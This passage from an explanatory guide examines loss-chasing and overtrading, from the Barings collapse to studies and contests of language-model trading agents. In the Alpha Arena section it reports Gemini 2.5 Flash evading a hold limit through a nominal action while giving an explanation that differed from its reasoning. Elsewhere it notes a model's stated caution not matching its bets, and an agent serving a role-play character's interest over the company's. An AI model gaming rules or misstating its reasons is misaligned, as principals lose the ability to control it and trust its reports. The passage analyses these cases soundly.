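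A gambler who doubles the bet after each loss and starts with 1,270 dollars has to stop after seven losses. Leeson could continue because he kept getting more money to bet with by hiding what he was doing. The exchange required a deposit for each open contract, so he had his staff record fictitious trades to make his positions look smaller. Brown and Steenbeek reproduce an example in which a fictitious sale of 26,000 contracts reduces the required deposit by more than 90%. Leeson also told Barings in London that he needed cash for low-risk trades and for clients whose payments were late. By the end, Barings had sent the Singapore office twice the group's capital.

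After an earthquake struck Kobe on January 17, 1995, the Nikkei fell and Leeson bought more. He briefly recovered the year's losses in early February, but most of the net loss came in the last two weeks of that month. If Barings had stopped him at the end of January, the total loss would have been about a quarter as large.

Records of Leeson's positions show that he added to a losing position, though not in the exact doubling sequence of 10, 20 and 40. Brown and Steenbeek found that in his final month his position grew as his losses grew, and that he sold only modest amounts, and did so when he was ahead. From November 1994 until the collapse, trading in Nikkei futures in Singapore also rose after days on which prices moved against him. This is weaker evidence than the position records, because the volume figures include everyone's trades and the same test showed no such pattern in Japanese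 government bond futures.

The Independent reported that the inquiry could not determine his motives, and that he was due a bonus of 450,000 pounds for 1994. According to The Herald, the governor of the Bank of England saw no evidence that he had benefited personally. Fear of exposure may have been motive enough. Once the hidden loss was large enough to end his career, a further loss would hardly have worsened his position, while a full recovery would have saved his career.

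### When adding after a loss makes sense

An agent sometimes has good reason to buy more of something that has fallen. One such reason is *rebalancing*, which means trading back to fixed shares of the account. Suppose the mandate is to keep half of a 10,000-dollar account in a share fund and half in cash. If the fund drops 20%, the account holds 4,000 dollars in the fund and 5,000 in cash, so the agent buys another 500 dollars of the fund. Unlike doubling, which increases the position after a loss, rebalancing shrinks it along with the account, in this case from 5,000 dollars to 4,500.

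If the fund then recovers to its old price, the account is worth $10,125, compared with $10,000 if the agent had done nothing. But if the fund falls 20% ten times in a row, the rebalanced account ends with about $3,490 and the untouched one with about $5,540. Rebalancing is therefore safer with a broad fund than with a single company that may never recover.

The same rule can also require selling. In the account with a leverage of 5, a 10% fall left a 45,000-dollar position backed by 5,000 dollars of capital. To return to a leverage of 5, the agent has to sell 20,000 dollars of shares. An agent that buys more because it considers rebalancing prudent, without checking its leverage, would do the opposite of what the rule requires.

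A lower price can also make a trade better. Suppose the agent buys a share at 100 dollars because it thinks the share is worth 120. If the price falls to 90 and the estimate is still right, the expected gain rises from 20% to 33%. *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* (Staw, 1981) gives a similar example of an investor who bought a share at 50 dollars and buys more at 20. The investor may be right about the share or may be throwing good money after bad, and we can't tell which from how convinced he is.

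A fall in price is evidence about value, since other people may know something the agent doesn't. Suppose the agent's own estimate is 120 dollars and the price falls from 100 to 90. If the agent combines its estimate with the market price, as in Benter's correction for horse races, and weights them equally, its combined estimate falls from 110 dollars to 105. The expected gain rises from 10% to about 17%, but this justifies a larger share of the capital only if volatility hasn't risen much. The Kelly fraction divides the expected gain by the variance, so a 30% rise in volatility cancels the whole increase.

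To tell a good reason for adding from loss-chasing, the agent can ask: would it open this position now, at this size, if it held nothing? It should imagine that the whole account is in cash at its current value, and work out what it would buy at today's prices with today's estimates. The trade is then

(share of capital it would choose now × current account value) − current position.

The purchase price and the past loss don't appear in this formula. The rebalancer with 9,000 dollars would put 4,500 into the fund, so buying 500 dollars more passes the test. The doubler with 640 dollars left would not stake all of it on a fair coin, so that bet fails. Leeson's final position also fails, since no bank with 350 million pounds of capital would open it if it didn't already hold it. Taxes and trading costs are a good reason to ignore small differences between the position the agent has and the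 one it would choose.

Staw's experiment suggests a way to carry out the test. The students who had inherited the first decision were less attached to it, and a developer can arrange something similar by giving the test to a fresh copy of the model that hasn't seen the trading history. The copy would receive the mandate, the account's total value and current market information, but not the holdings or what they cost. The main agent would then use the holdings to calculate the trade. The copy may still overestimate the edge, because it is the same model reading the same news.

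The test has to cover the whole position, including the part the agent already owns. Otherwise an agent could buy 500 dollars more at prices of 90, 80 and 70, and each purchase would look modest on its own. The test can't replace the mandate's limits. An agent that is wrong about a share's value may answer yes at every price on the way down, so it also needs a stop rule, which is a condition set in advance for closing the position.

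## Do language models chase losses?

An agent chases a loss when it takes more risk than it would with the same balance and odds but no earlier loss. This is hard to observe because a model that goes broke at a slot machine may have chased its losses, or it may have bet too much from the start, played for too long, or followed an instruction that only large bets could satisfy. Several research teams ran experiments of this kind in 2025 and 2026. Much of the behaviour they observed has a simpler explanation than the addiction or human bias that some of them describe.

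### A losing game with 100 dollars

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had four models play a slot machine, starting each game with $100 in play money. Each bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so it returned 90 cents per dollar on average, and the best decision was to quit before the first round. In each round, the prompt showed the model its balance and last five results, and the model chose whether to bet or quit. After three losses in a row, the prompt also included a warning.

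In half of the games every stake was 10 dollars. In the other half the model chose its own stake, between 5 and 100 dollars. The basic prompt already contained the odds and the payout, and the researchers added every possible combination of five further lines:

- a goal of doubling the money to 200 dollars
- an instruction to maximise rewards
- a hint that the machine might have a hidden pattern
- a reminder of the payout
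- a reminder that a 30% win rate means losing about 70% of the time

This makes 32 prompts. With two kinds of stake and 50 repetitions of each combination, each model played 3,200 games, for a total of 12,800 across all models. In the table, the average free stake is the total amount staked divided by the number of rounds.

| Model | Bankrupt, 10-dollar stakes | Rounds played | Bankrupt, free stakes | Rounds played | Average free stake |
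|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (OpenAI) | 0% | 2.6 | 6.3% | 7.6 | $11 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Anthropic) | 0% | 5.2 | 20.5% | 27.5 | $18 |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 0% | 1.8 | 21.3% | 5.5 | $23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 3.1% | 5.8 | 48.1% | 3.9 | $45 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that more autonomy leads models to take more risk, and that the models have internalised the biases of human gamblers. The results show that these models, when free to choose, often lose everything in a game they should never have entered, but provide much weaker evidence about why.

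### What the 10-dollar stake rules out

An agent that bets 10 dollars a round needs at least ten rounds to lose 100 dollars. The models played between about two and six rounds on average, so most of these games ended before bankruptcy was possible. Even an agent that plays exactly ten rounds goes broke only if it loses all ten, which has a probability of 2.8%.

If the fixed stake had been 50 dollars, an agent with no freedom to choose anything would have gone broke in two rounds 49% of the time. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of freedom from the effect of larger stakes. A better control would have fixed each model's stake at the average it chose for itself.

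Long play is enough to explain Claude 3.5 Haiku's bankruptcies. A gambler who stakes 10 dollars every time and intends to play 27 rounds goes broke in about 25% of games. Haiku averaged 27.5 rounds with free stakes and went broke in 20.5% of games. The comparison is rough because the average hides how much the games varied in length. It also doesn't explain why Haiku played five times as long when it could choose its stake.

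The bankruptcy rate is also a poor measure of how much a principal would lose. The machine keeps an average of 10% of every dollar staked, however the agent divides its bets. When the models chose their own stakes, Haiku lost an average of $52 per game and Gemini lost $27, although Gemini went broke more than twice as often. When stakes were fixed at $10, no model lost more than about $5 per game on average.

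### An index that contains the result

To measure irrational betting, Lee and colleagues combined three quantities:

I = 0.4 × A + 0.3 × C + 0.3 × E.

*A* is the average share of the balance that the model stakes. *C* is the share of losses after which the model raises its next stake. *E* is the share of bets that risk at least half the balance. Across the 32 prompts, the correlation between this index and the bankruptcy rate was between 0.77 and 0.93, depending on the model. The researchers take this as evidence that bankruptcy is associated with symptoms of gambling addiction.

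But 70% of the index measures the size of bets relative to the balance, and an agent can only go broke by betting everything it has left, so a strong correlation with bankruptcy is partly built into the measure. An agent that bets all 100 dollars in the first round and loses scores 0.7, although it had no earlier loss to chase. One that bets 10 dollars once and quits scores 0.04.

Only *C* concerns loss-chasing, and its correlation with bankruptcy was inconsistent across models. It was 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini but −0.55 for Haiku, so prompts that made Haiku raise its stake more often after a loss tended to lead to fewer bankruptcies.

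### After wins and after losses

On average, the models raised their stake 14.5% of the time after one win and 22% of the time after five straight wins. After losses they raised it only 7% to 10% of the time, however long the losing streak, unlike a gambler who doubles after every loss. They also kept playing more often after wins (81% to 89%) than after losses (76% to 80%). However, the appendix puts Haiku's rate of raising its stake after a single loss near 60%, which is difficult to reconcile with an average of at most 10% across four models.

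Lee and colleagues call the main pattern win-chasing and compare it with the house-money effect in people, but it could also be proportional betting. An agent that always stakes 20% of its balance bets 20 dollars out of 100. If it wins, its balance rises to 140 dollars and it bets 28 next, and if it loses, its balance falls to 80 dollars and it bets 16. The Kelly formula also stakes a fraction of the balance, although the right fraction in this game is zero. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing the stake as a share of the balance after wins and after losses, but the streak results count increases in dollars.

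Some games do contain explicit loss-chasing. In the sixth round of one game, GPT-4o-mini wrote that "a win could help recover some of the losses", staked its last 80 dollars and lost. In another game, the model had 260 dollars, set itself a target of 400 and staked everything. It won, then staked all 780 dollars and lost. The 260- and 780-dollar bets exceeded the 100-dollar maximum in the experiment's design, so that limit apparently didn't apply in every game.

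### A target and an order to maximise

The added goal of 200 dollars and instruction to maximise rewards each led to more bankruptcies, more rounds and larger bets, mostly when the model could choose its stake. The reminder of the payout raised the bankruptcy rate by 8.7 percentage points, even though the basic prompt already stated the payout. The reminder that the model would lose 70% of the time was equally redundant, but it lowered the rate slightly. Emphasis alone seems to have changed how much the models risked.

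Bankruptcies under the 200-dollar goal are not evidence of a bias, because large bets are the best way to reach a target when the odds are unfavourable, as with the principal who wanted his 9,000-dollar account back at 10,000. An agent that always stakes just enough to reach 200 dollars with one win, or everything it has if that isn't enough, succeeds in about 45% of games and goes broke in the rest. An agent that stakes 10 dollars at a time until it reaches the target or runs out of money succeeds in only about 25%.

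The instruction to maximise rewards is different. Quitting at once maximises the expected balance in this game, so models that responded by playing more made a mistake.

### Features inside a small model

Lee and colleagues also looked for the cause inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta whose internal activity anyone can inspect. The model went bankrupt in 211 of 6,400 games. The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that splits a model's activity into thousands of features, each of which ideally stands for one thing. They found 3,365 features whose average strength differed between games that ended in bankruptcy and games the model chose to end.

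They then changed one feature at a time to its average value from one group or the other and let the model decide again. This had a measurable effect for 441 features, 361 of them "safe" and 80 "risky". In risky situations, the safe features raised the rate of stopping by 28.4% and lowered bankruptcy by 14.2%. The risky ones raised bankruptcy by 11.7%. (The paper's summary of this experiment gives the fall in bankruptcy as 29.6%, but that figure is the rise in stopping in safe situations.)

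The intervention shows that some features influence whether the model quits, but not that they represent an attitude to risk. The researchers recorded the features at the last decision of each game, which was to bet in the games that ended in bankruptcy and to quit in the others. The features may therefore represent little more than the model's upcoming choice to bet or quit. One could check this by comparing rounds in which the model bets a small amount with rounds in which it bets nearly everything, since it keeps playing in both.

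### One model with a failing division

Experiments on escalation of commitment avoid some of these problems because they vary the history and keep the decision the same. Barkett and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the task from Staw's experiment, with $20 million to divide. When the division that received the first investment had since declined, the model gave it $4.65 million on average if the model had made that investment itself and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. When the division had recovered, the model gave it about $14 million in either case.

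Unlike Staw's students, who had favoured their own failing choice, o4-mini gave its own the least money, even though it was told in the prompt that its job depended on sound judgment. It never gave that choice more than 8 million dollars in 500 trials. In 500 trials as an adviser, it never endorsed a vice-president's proposal to put more money into a failing division.

In other trials, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages before the decision. They escalated in 99.2% of 251 trials when the copies were equals, and in 46.2% of 249 trials when one copy decided and the other only advised.

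Many trading systems have several copies of a model debate each decision, so this would be a serious finding if it holds. But the published numbers contradict each other. The study gives the average share of the money that went to the consumer products division as 0.992 for the equals and 0.462 for the pairs with a decision-maker, exactly the same figures as the escalation rates. It gives the average over all the trials as 0.487, but two groups of almost equal size with those averages would average about 0.73 together. The study also discusses these trials alongside the rational ones in one place and describes them as near-universal escalation in another. Somebody should repeat the experiment before a developer relies on it.

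In the other version, the model played a finance executive who had championed one division for more than twenty years. The division was in decline, his stock options depended on it, and he faced a divorce, tuition bills and the possible loss of his job. The model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget on average, and at least 60% in more than 97% of 2,000 trials.

The study had no comparison group without the pressures, so it isn't clear which of them mattered. The options alone give the executive a private reason to favour the division, much like the trader's bonus in the previous section. The model seems to have acted in the character's interest instead of the company's. Developers are unlikely to write a divorce into a trading agent's prompt, but they may well tell it that it is a star trader with a reputation to protect, or that it will be replaced if it underperforms.

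### Selling winners in a market of models

Many losses grow without any new purchase, because the investor doesn't sell. The *disposition effect* is the tendency to sell winning positions too early and keep losing ones too long. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) looked for this effect in simulated markets where language models traded with each other.

The study used fourteen models. In most markets, twenty copies of the same model each started with 100 units of cash and 4 shares and traded for 20 periods. Cash earned 5% interest per period, and each share paid a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, an average of 0.7. Each remaining share paid 14 at the end. A share was therefore worth 0.7 / 0.05 = 14 at all times, and the prompt included this calculation. Agents could not borrow or sell short.

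When the last price was above an agent's average purchase price, the agent was 3.9 percentage points more likely to offer more shares for sale than it tried to buy. Other versions of the calculation gave differences of 1.6 to 5.0 points. The difference remained after Ouyang and Sui accounted for the agents' own price forecasts, and they interpret it as a human bias that the models have inherited.

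A perfectly rational trader would show at least part of the same pattern, which weakens the interpretation. Ouyang and Sui set the purchase price of the original 4 shares at 14, which is also what a share is worth. For an agent that has bought no more shares, a gain therefore means that the price is above the share's value and the agent should sell, while a loss means that the share is cheap and worth keeping. Controlling for the forecasts only partly solves this, because a forecast of next period's price isn't the same as the share's value. A cleaner test would give two agents identical holdings and forecasts but different purchase prices.

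On average, the markets formed a bubble, with the price rising above 14 in the early periods, peaking and falling back. The results varied widely between models. The price was typically about 10.7 away from the share's value in markets made up of Llama 3.1 70B and about 10.3 away with GPT-4o-mini, but only about 0.2 away with the later Llama 3.3 70B. Newer versions weren't always closer, since the typical error was 5.2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4.3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

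The agents expected price rises to continue. After the price rose 10% in one period, they raised their forecast of the return over the next ten by about 4 to 6 percentage points, although nothing about the share had changed. They also acted on their forecasts much more consistently than human investors do. When the share was overpriced, more of them wrote that they knew this and planned to sell to someone else at a higher price.

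So the agents took more risk after good results in these markets, as they did at the slot machine. This can be as costly as loss-chasing. An agent that pays 25 for a share and holds it to the end receives 14 for it.

Instructions changed the outcome considerably. The figures, which fall between 14 and 23, only make sense as average prices, though Ouyang and Sui describe them as changes in the agents' reasoning.

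| Behaviour named in the instruction | Price when encouraged | Price when discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Following price trends | 22.3 | 15.4 |
| Belief that "this time is different" | 22.5 | 14.9 |
| Loss aversion | 14.1 | 16.8 |
| Disposition effect | 15.2 | 16.5 |

Without any of these instructions, the average was 17.0. Encouraging loss aversion brought the price almost exactly to the share's value. Neither instruction about the disposition effect made a statistically significant difference, so a developer can't assume that a line in the prompt will make an agent sell its losing investments.

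### When the explanation and the bet come apart

If a model says it is being careful, a principal might take this as a sign that it isn't chasing losses. Dubedy (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, tested how well such statements match a model's behavior. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played slot machines as a rich, middle-income or poor person, with $10,000, $500 or $50 respectively. It could stop at any time and didn't know the odds. In each round, it also rated the risk and the machine's fairness, and stated its emotion and strategy.

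The poor persona played 37.4 rounds on average, the middle-income one 7.8 and the rich one 1.1. Sessions were limited to 50 rounds, and at least half of the poor persona's sessions reached that limit. Dubedy takes this as a sign that the model behaves as prospect theory predicts. But the prompt asked the poor persona to "take calculated risks" and the rich one to avoid unnecessary risk, so the models may have been following those instructions. The personas also differed in wealth by a factor of 200, and no version combined one persona's balance with another's instructions.

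The model's statements were a poor guide to its bets. In 302 rounds on a machine that won only 35% of the time, the model's output described the poor persona as cautious but its strategy as risk-seeking. The persona's risk rating hardly changed between the first round and the fiftieth, whatever the results. The correlation between risk rating and bet size was 0.07 for the middle-income persona, which is almost no relationship, and −0.41 for the poor persona. Dubedy treats the negative correlation as an inconsistency, but a careful player would bet less when the risk seems higher.

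Other statements were more informative. The model's forecasts averaged a gain of 2.55 when it continued and a loss of 9.58 when it stopped. In the simulated markets, an agent's written plan to buy also predicted its next order well. A forecast or a plan may therefore be worth recording, while a principal can learn very little from a word like "cautious". Neither kind of statement proves what caused the decision.

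The persona study found no general loss-chasing either. The middle-income persona bet about 30 dollars after two or more wins and 25 after losses, and the poor persona's bets hardly depended on recent results. On one machine, they should have bet more after losing. Its chance of winning started at 40% and rose by 5 points with each loss, so after three losses an even-money bet had a positive expected return. GPT-4.1 couldn't distinguish this machine from the one with a fixed 35% chance of winning, and gave the two nearly the same fairness rating.

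### When models escalate and when they don't

There is only limited evidence that language models raise their bets because they have just lost. It comes mainly from individual games and from one component of the slot-machine index, and that component gives conflicting results across models. Models often take too much risk for other reasons, several of which the prompt writer controls.

An agent given a target it can reach only through large bets will make large bets, and one given a role with a personal interest in a failing project will probably spend more on it. Even an instruction that sounds prudent can backfire. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, had agents trade five US stocks over the prices of 2024 and decide every ten trading days whether to change their trading style. Half of the agents were described in their prompt as loss-averse.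 With all four models tested, these agents were more inclined to stay with their style after their returns had dropped, scoring higher on this measure than agents without the prompt in about 76% to 84% of pairwise comparisons. The prompt described how a loss-averse trader decides, so the agents may again have been following instructions. Still, loss aversion kept them in an underperforming strategy, although it had stopped buyers from purchasing an overpriced share in the other experiment.

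Models seem to escalate least when they decide alone, with a plain task and no personal stake in the result. The best evidence comes from a single model, o4-mini, whose task included full financial results for both divisions. A trading agent often has to decide with much less information.

Warnings about bias aren't a dependable remedy. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three older models on four kinds of bias in judgment, including giving weight to money already spent. Prompts meant to reduce these biases lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. That figure combines all four kinds, so it may not hold for past spending alone. In the simulated markets, by contrast, instructions against trend-following worked.

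Newer models may behave differently, but the direction is uncertain. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, gave four generations of OpenAI models 90 choices between a sure result and an even-odds gamble, and compared them with 747 people. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.1, each generation gambled more often, and GPT-4.1 gambled about as often as the people. It also gave losses no more weight than equal gains, and if anything less. Their analysis treats each choice as independent of earlier results, so it measures appetite for risk, not loss-chasing. The trend doesn't clearly continue into 2026, since Mikaelson and colleagues found GPT-5.6 Sol close to risk-neutral and Claude Opus 5 somewhat cautious.

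The slot-machine and escalation experiments all used models from 2025 or earlier, and no one appears to have published a repeat on the frontier models of 2026. KellyBench used models from early 2026, but it offers only a few individual cases relevant to loss-chasing.

A developer can run the missing test before giving an agent any money. In every run, the agent gets the same mandate, market information and $10,000 balance, but the account has fallen from $12,000 in half the runs and risen from $8,000 in the other half. If the agent chooses larger positions after the fall than after the rise, it is chasing losses. About 200 runs with each history should be enough to detect an increase from 10% to 20% in how often it adds to a position. If the history makes a difference, that is a good reason to let a fresh copy of the model set position sizes, as suggested earlier.

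## Why do agents trade too much, and what does it cost?

An agent that never raises its bets after a loss can still use up an account by paying to trade. Suppose an exchange charges 0.05% of a position's value each time the agent opens or closes it, and the agent uses a leverage of 10. Opening a position then costs 0.5% of the capital and closing it costs another 0.5%, so each *round trip* costs 1%. After 50 round trips with no gain or loss on price, the account holds

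10,000 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 6,050 dollars,

a loss of 39.5%. Without leverage, the same 50 round trips cost 4.9%. An agent is *overtrading* when it trades so often that the costs exceed the profit it can expect from the trades.

### The edge a trade needs

Besides the exchange's fee, the agent pays the gap between buying and selling prices, called the *bid-ask spread*, once per round trip. *Slippage* is any further difference between the price the agent expected and the price it gets, for example because the market moved while the model was producing its answer. Each call to the model costs money too, even if the agent decides not to trade.

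Let *c* be the fees, spread and slippage of a round trip as a share of the position, *S* the position's value and *m* the dollars spent on model calls for the trade. To break even, the agent needs an expected price gain of

c + m/S.

If fees come to 0.1% and spread and slippage to 0.02% each, *c* is 0.14%. Fifty model calls at one cent each cost another 0.005% of a $10,000 position, but 0.5% of a $100 one. Leverage doesn't help, because it multiplies the fees along with the gain.

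Now suppose the price moves by a fraction *a*, in the agent's favour with probability *p* and against it otherwise. The agent breaks even when

p(a − c) − (1 − p)(a + c) = 0, or p = 1/2 + c/(2a).

The cost is the same however long the agent holds the position, while the typical price move grows with the square root of time. For an asset with a daily volatility of 2% that trades around the clock, this gives:

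| Holding time | Typical move | Chance of winning needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 0.09% | No chance is high enough |
| 1 hour | 0.41% | 67% |
| 1 day | 2% | 53.5% |
| 1 week | 5.3% | 51.3% |

An agent that closes every position after three minutes loses money on typical moves even if it predicts all of them correctly.

### The no-trade region

An agent that aims to keep half of an account in shares will nearly always be slightly off target, because prices move. In the growth approximation used for the Kelly fraction, being off by δ lowers growth by σ²δ²/2, while the cost of correcting the error is proportional to δ. When δ is small enough, correcting the error therefore costs more than leaving it, and the agent should not trade. The hedging networks learned this kind of no-trade region.

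For a principal with logarithmic utility, a target share *w* and a small cost *k* per dollar traded, the region extends on each side of the target by about

(1.5 × k × w²(1 − w)²)^(1/3).

With a target of 50% in shares and a trading cost of 0.1%, the agent should ignore errors of up to 4.5 percentage points. It doesn't trade while shares make up between 45.5% and 54.5% of the account, so the price has to rise by about 20% or fall by about 17% before the first trade. The width of this range depends on the cube root of the trading cost, so even very low costs justify a fairly wide range. If trading costs only 0.01%, the agent should still ignore errors of up to 2 points.

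When the share leaves the region, the agent should trade only back to the nearest edge. In the earlier rebalancing example, the agent bought 500 dollars of the fund to get back to half. At a trading cost of 0.1%, buying about 90 dollars would have been enough. If every order also has a fixed cost, such as a minimum commission, the agent should trade less often and move the share further inside the region each time.

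The same reasoning applies when the target moves. If the agent reads the news and raises its ideal share from 50% to 52%, the current holding is still inside the new region, so the agent doesn't need to trade. The formula assumes that the agent knows the expected return and that volatility is constant. An agent that must estimate both has even less reason to act on small revisions, because many will be noise.

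### What frequent trading cost households

The best-known evidence on overtrading is about human investors. In *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000), Brad Barber and Terrance Odean studied 66,465 households with accounts at a large American discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The average household replaced about three quarters of its shares each year and earned 16.4% a year after costs, while the market returned 17.9%. The fifth of households that traded most earned 11.4%, and the fifth that traded least earned 18.5%.

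Before costs, the groups earned about the same, so the frequent traders' share choices were about average. Without that comparison, poor choices could have explained their lower returns after costs, because the households weren't assigned to trade more or less. Frequent traders paid a lot to trade, as a typical round trip cost about 3% in commissions and 1% in spread.

Many brokers now charge no commission on American shares, so the same trading would cost much less today. But an agent can trade far more often than a person. At 0.14% per round trip, about 29 round trips would cost as much as a single round trip cost those households.

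### Alpha Arena

The most widely reported test of language models with real money is Alpha Arena, a contest run by the AI research company Nof1. From October 18 to November 3, 2025, six models each traded $10,000 on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid. They traded perpetual futures, which are futures without an expiry date, on six cryptocurrencies, and they could use leverage. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the rules. All six models received the same instructions, prices and indicators, but no news. Every two to three minutes, the software prompted each model to choose whether to open, hold or close a position. A model couldn't add to a position or sell part of it.

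Four of the six lost money. Nof1 published its post before the contest ended, so it doesn't give final balances, and press reports give different ones. The second column of the table comes from Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. Its figures match the 22.3% gain for Qwen and the loss of more than 62% for GPT-5 that Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* attributes to the organisers. The last column comes from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, which cites Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, but adds that the contest's website showed different figures.

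| Model | Profit or loss | Final balance | Balance in ForkLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max (Alibaba) | +$2,232 | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (DeepSeek) | +$489 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | −$3,081 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | −$4,531 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | −$5,671 | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | −$6,267 | $3,733 | $4,126 |

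On the figures in the second column, the six accounts together lost 28% of their capital.

Claude made the fewest trades, 38, and Gemini the most, 238, according to Protos. Qwen made only 43, according to 新浪网's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). It still paid the most in fees, $1,654 compared with Gemini's $1,331. That is about $38 per trade for Qwen and less than $6 for Gemini, because fees depend on the value traded and Qwen took much larger positions. Fees used up about 43% of what Qwen would otherwise have gained. Gemini would have lost about $4,340 even without fees, so most of its loss came from the trades themselves.

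Nof1's early trial runs, held before the contest, give clearer evidence of overtrading. Trading costs dominated the results because the models kept taking small, quick profits that were worth less than the fees. Nof1 then rewrote the prompt to require a plan for closing each position, encourage fewer and larger positions, introduce leverage, and tie position size to the model's stated confidence.

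This probably reduced the number of trades, but it also made each one riskier. Larger positions save on fees only if the agent waits for larger price moves. Stated confidence is also a poor basis for sizing positions. Qwen regularly reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, but Nof1 found that confidence seemed unrelated to trading results. Nof1 changed several things at once and published no comparison, so it is impossible to tell which changes helped.

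### What 17 days can show

On October 27, Qwen and DeepSeek had about doubled their money, but a week later they had lost most of the gain. If the contest had ended on October 27, people might have taken the results as proof that language models can trade.

*Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) tested how impressive the lead was by simulating a trader that made random decisions on the same cryptocurrencies, with similar leverage and trading frequency. The random trader did as well as the best model about 10% of the time. The comparison seems to use the leaders' results from late October, before the market turned. It also favors the models, because it compares the best of six with a single random trader. If six random traders were independent, at least one would do this well about 47% of the time.

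A rough calculation also suggests that luck could explain Qwen's final gain of 22%. If a leveraged crypto account has a daily volatility of 10%, its result over 17 days has a standard deviation of about 41%, which puts the gain only about half a standard deviation above zero. Even a very large edge of 0.5% a day would take about 1,600 days to distinguish from luck by the usual standard of two standard errors. As with KellyBench, extra runs over the same dates would help less than one might expect.

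The contest is more informative about behaviour because each model made thousands of decisions. In Nof1's trial runs, Gemini was consistently the most active, Grok was usually the least active, and Claude almost never bet on falling prices. But Qwen's next season suggests that these habits may not carry over to another market or prompt.

### The season on US stocks

For two weeks in late November and early December 2025, eight models traded tokens that track US technology shares. Each model had four separate $10,000 accounts: one with a basic prompt, one that required strict limits on losses, one in which the model saw its rivals' results, and one that allowed very high leverage. Only 6 of the 32 accounts made a profit, and all 32 together lost about a third of their capital, according to a Bloomberg report in ThinkAdvisor (2026).

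Grok 4.20 had the best result, gaining 34.6% with 158 trades in the version where models could see their rivals. With the same prompt, Qwen made 1,418 trades, about a hundred a day, after making only 43 in the whole first season. Neither report gives the costs or sizes of these trades. If each were a round trip that cost 0.1% on a position as large as the account, costs alone would take about 15% of the capital over 158 trades and 76% over 1,418. 新浪网 notes that nobody can tell whether Grok traded little because it saw its rivals' results or because of the market.

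Nof1 has not held a season in 2026. By May it was preparing a second season, in which models could search the web and think for longer, but that season had not begun by late November.

Other contests had similar results. The blog Flat Circle followed 11 of them, and ThinkAdvisor reports that at least one model made money in each, but the median model made money in only two. With several models in each contest, we would expect at least one to make money by luck.

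Longer simulations offer better evidence on costs. *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (2026) compared five existing trading systems based on language models with a portfolio that held equal amounts of each asset. It compared their *Sharpe ratios*, the return above cash divided by volatility. Turnover here is the value traded in a year divided by the portfolio's value.

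| System | Turnover per year | Sharpe ratio without costs | Sharpe ratio at a cost of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts | 6 | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| FinCon | 14 | 1.14 | 1.11 |
| TradingAgents | 147 | 1.19 | 0.89 |
| CryptoTrade | 181 | 1.31 | 0.95 |
| FSReason | 189 | 1.18 | 0.80 |
| FinMem | 193 | 1.25 | 0.87 |

Four of the five did better than equal amounts before trading costs, but none did after them. The four lost their advantage once trading cost between 0.011% and 0.048% of the value traded, all below the 0.05% fee at the start of this section. A test that leaves out costs can therefore reverse the ranking.

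### Why agents trade so much

The most obvious cause is that developers ask agents to decide very often. Nof1 describes a bitcoin position that Claude held for almost 16 hours, during which the software prompted it 443 times for a decision. A model with a 1% chance of closing the position for no good reason at each prompt would hold it through all 443 only about 1.2% of the time. Claude held until the position closed automatically at its profit target, so frequent prompts don't always lead to overtrading, but a model must be extremely consistent to avoid it. Agents are also prompted often outside contests. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) records about a hundred model calls a day for each of 3,505 user-funded agents.

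The list of permitted actions can also favour trading. Most stock-trading systems based on language models choose between buying, holding and selling a single asset, according to *LiveTradeBench* (2025). Two of the three options are trades, so a model that had no useful information and picked at random would trade two thirds of the time. Such a list also gives the agent no way to express a preference for slightly more of an asset when that preference is too weak to justify the cost of trading.

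Nof1 tested a rule that limited a model to three holds in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash got around the limit by submitting a new trading plan, which counted as an action, and then went back to holding. Nof1 finds it worrying that the model followed the letter of the rule while defeating its purpose. That concern is fair, and the explanation the model submitted also differed from its internal reasoning. But the rule was a bad one for an account that pays fees, because holding a fourth time is often the best decision.

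Agents may also mistake random price movements for meaningful ones. When Claude bought the bitcoin position, it wrote that the price was breaking out of its recent range with strong momentum. The ten latest prices, three minutes apart, differed by at most 0.35%, roughly what random movement would produce with a daily volatility of 2%. The latest price was also lower than the one from twelve minutes before. Claude may have had a longer period in mind, and the trade made about $1,800, but someone who reads a chart every few minutes will find many patterns like this one. In early versions, several models read the price list backwards, despite a note explaining the order, and mistook rises for falls.

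Finally, an agent's goal can make inactivity look like failure. Nof1 told the models to maximise profit and gave them the data "so you can discover alpha" (returns above the market's). The instruction to maximise rewards had a similar effect at the slot machine. An account left in cash is also unlikely to win a contest.

All these explanations are plausible, but nobody appears to have measured their separate effects. A simple experiment would be to run the same agent on the same prices, calling it every three minutes, every hour and every day, and compare the turnover.

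### How to make an agent trade less

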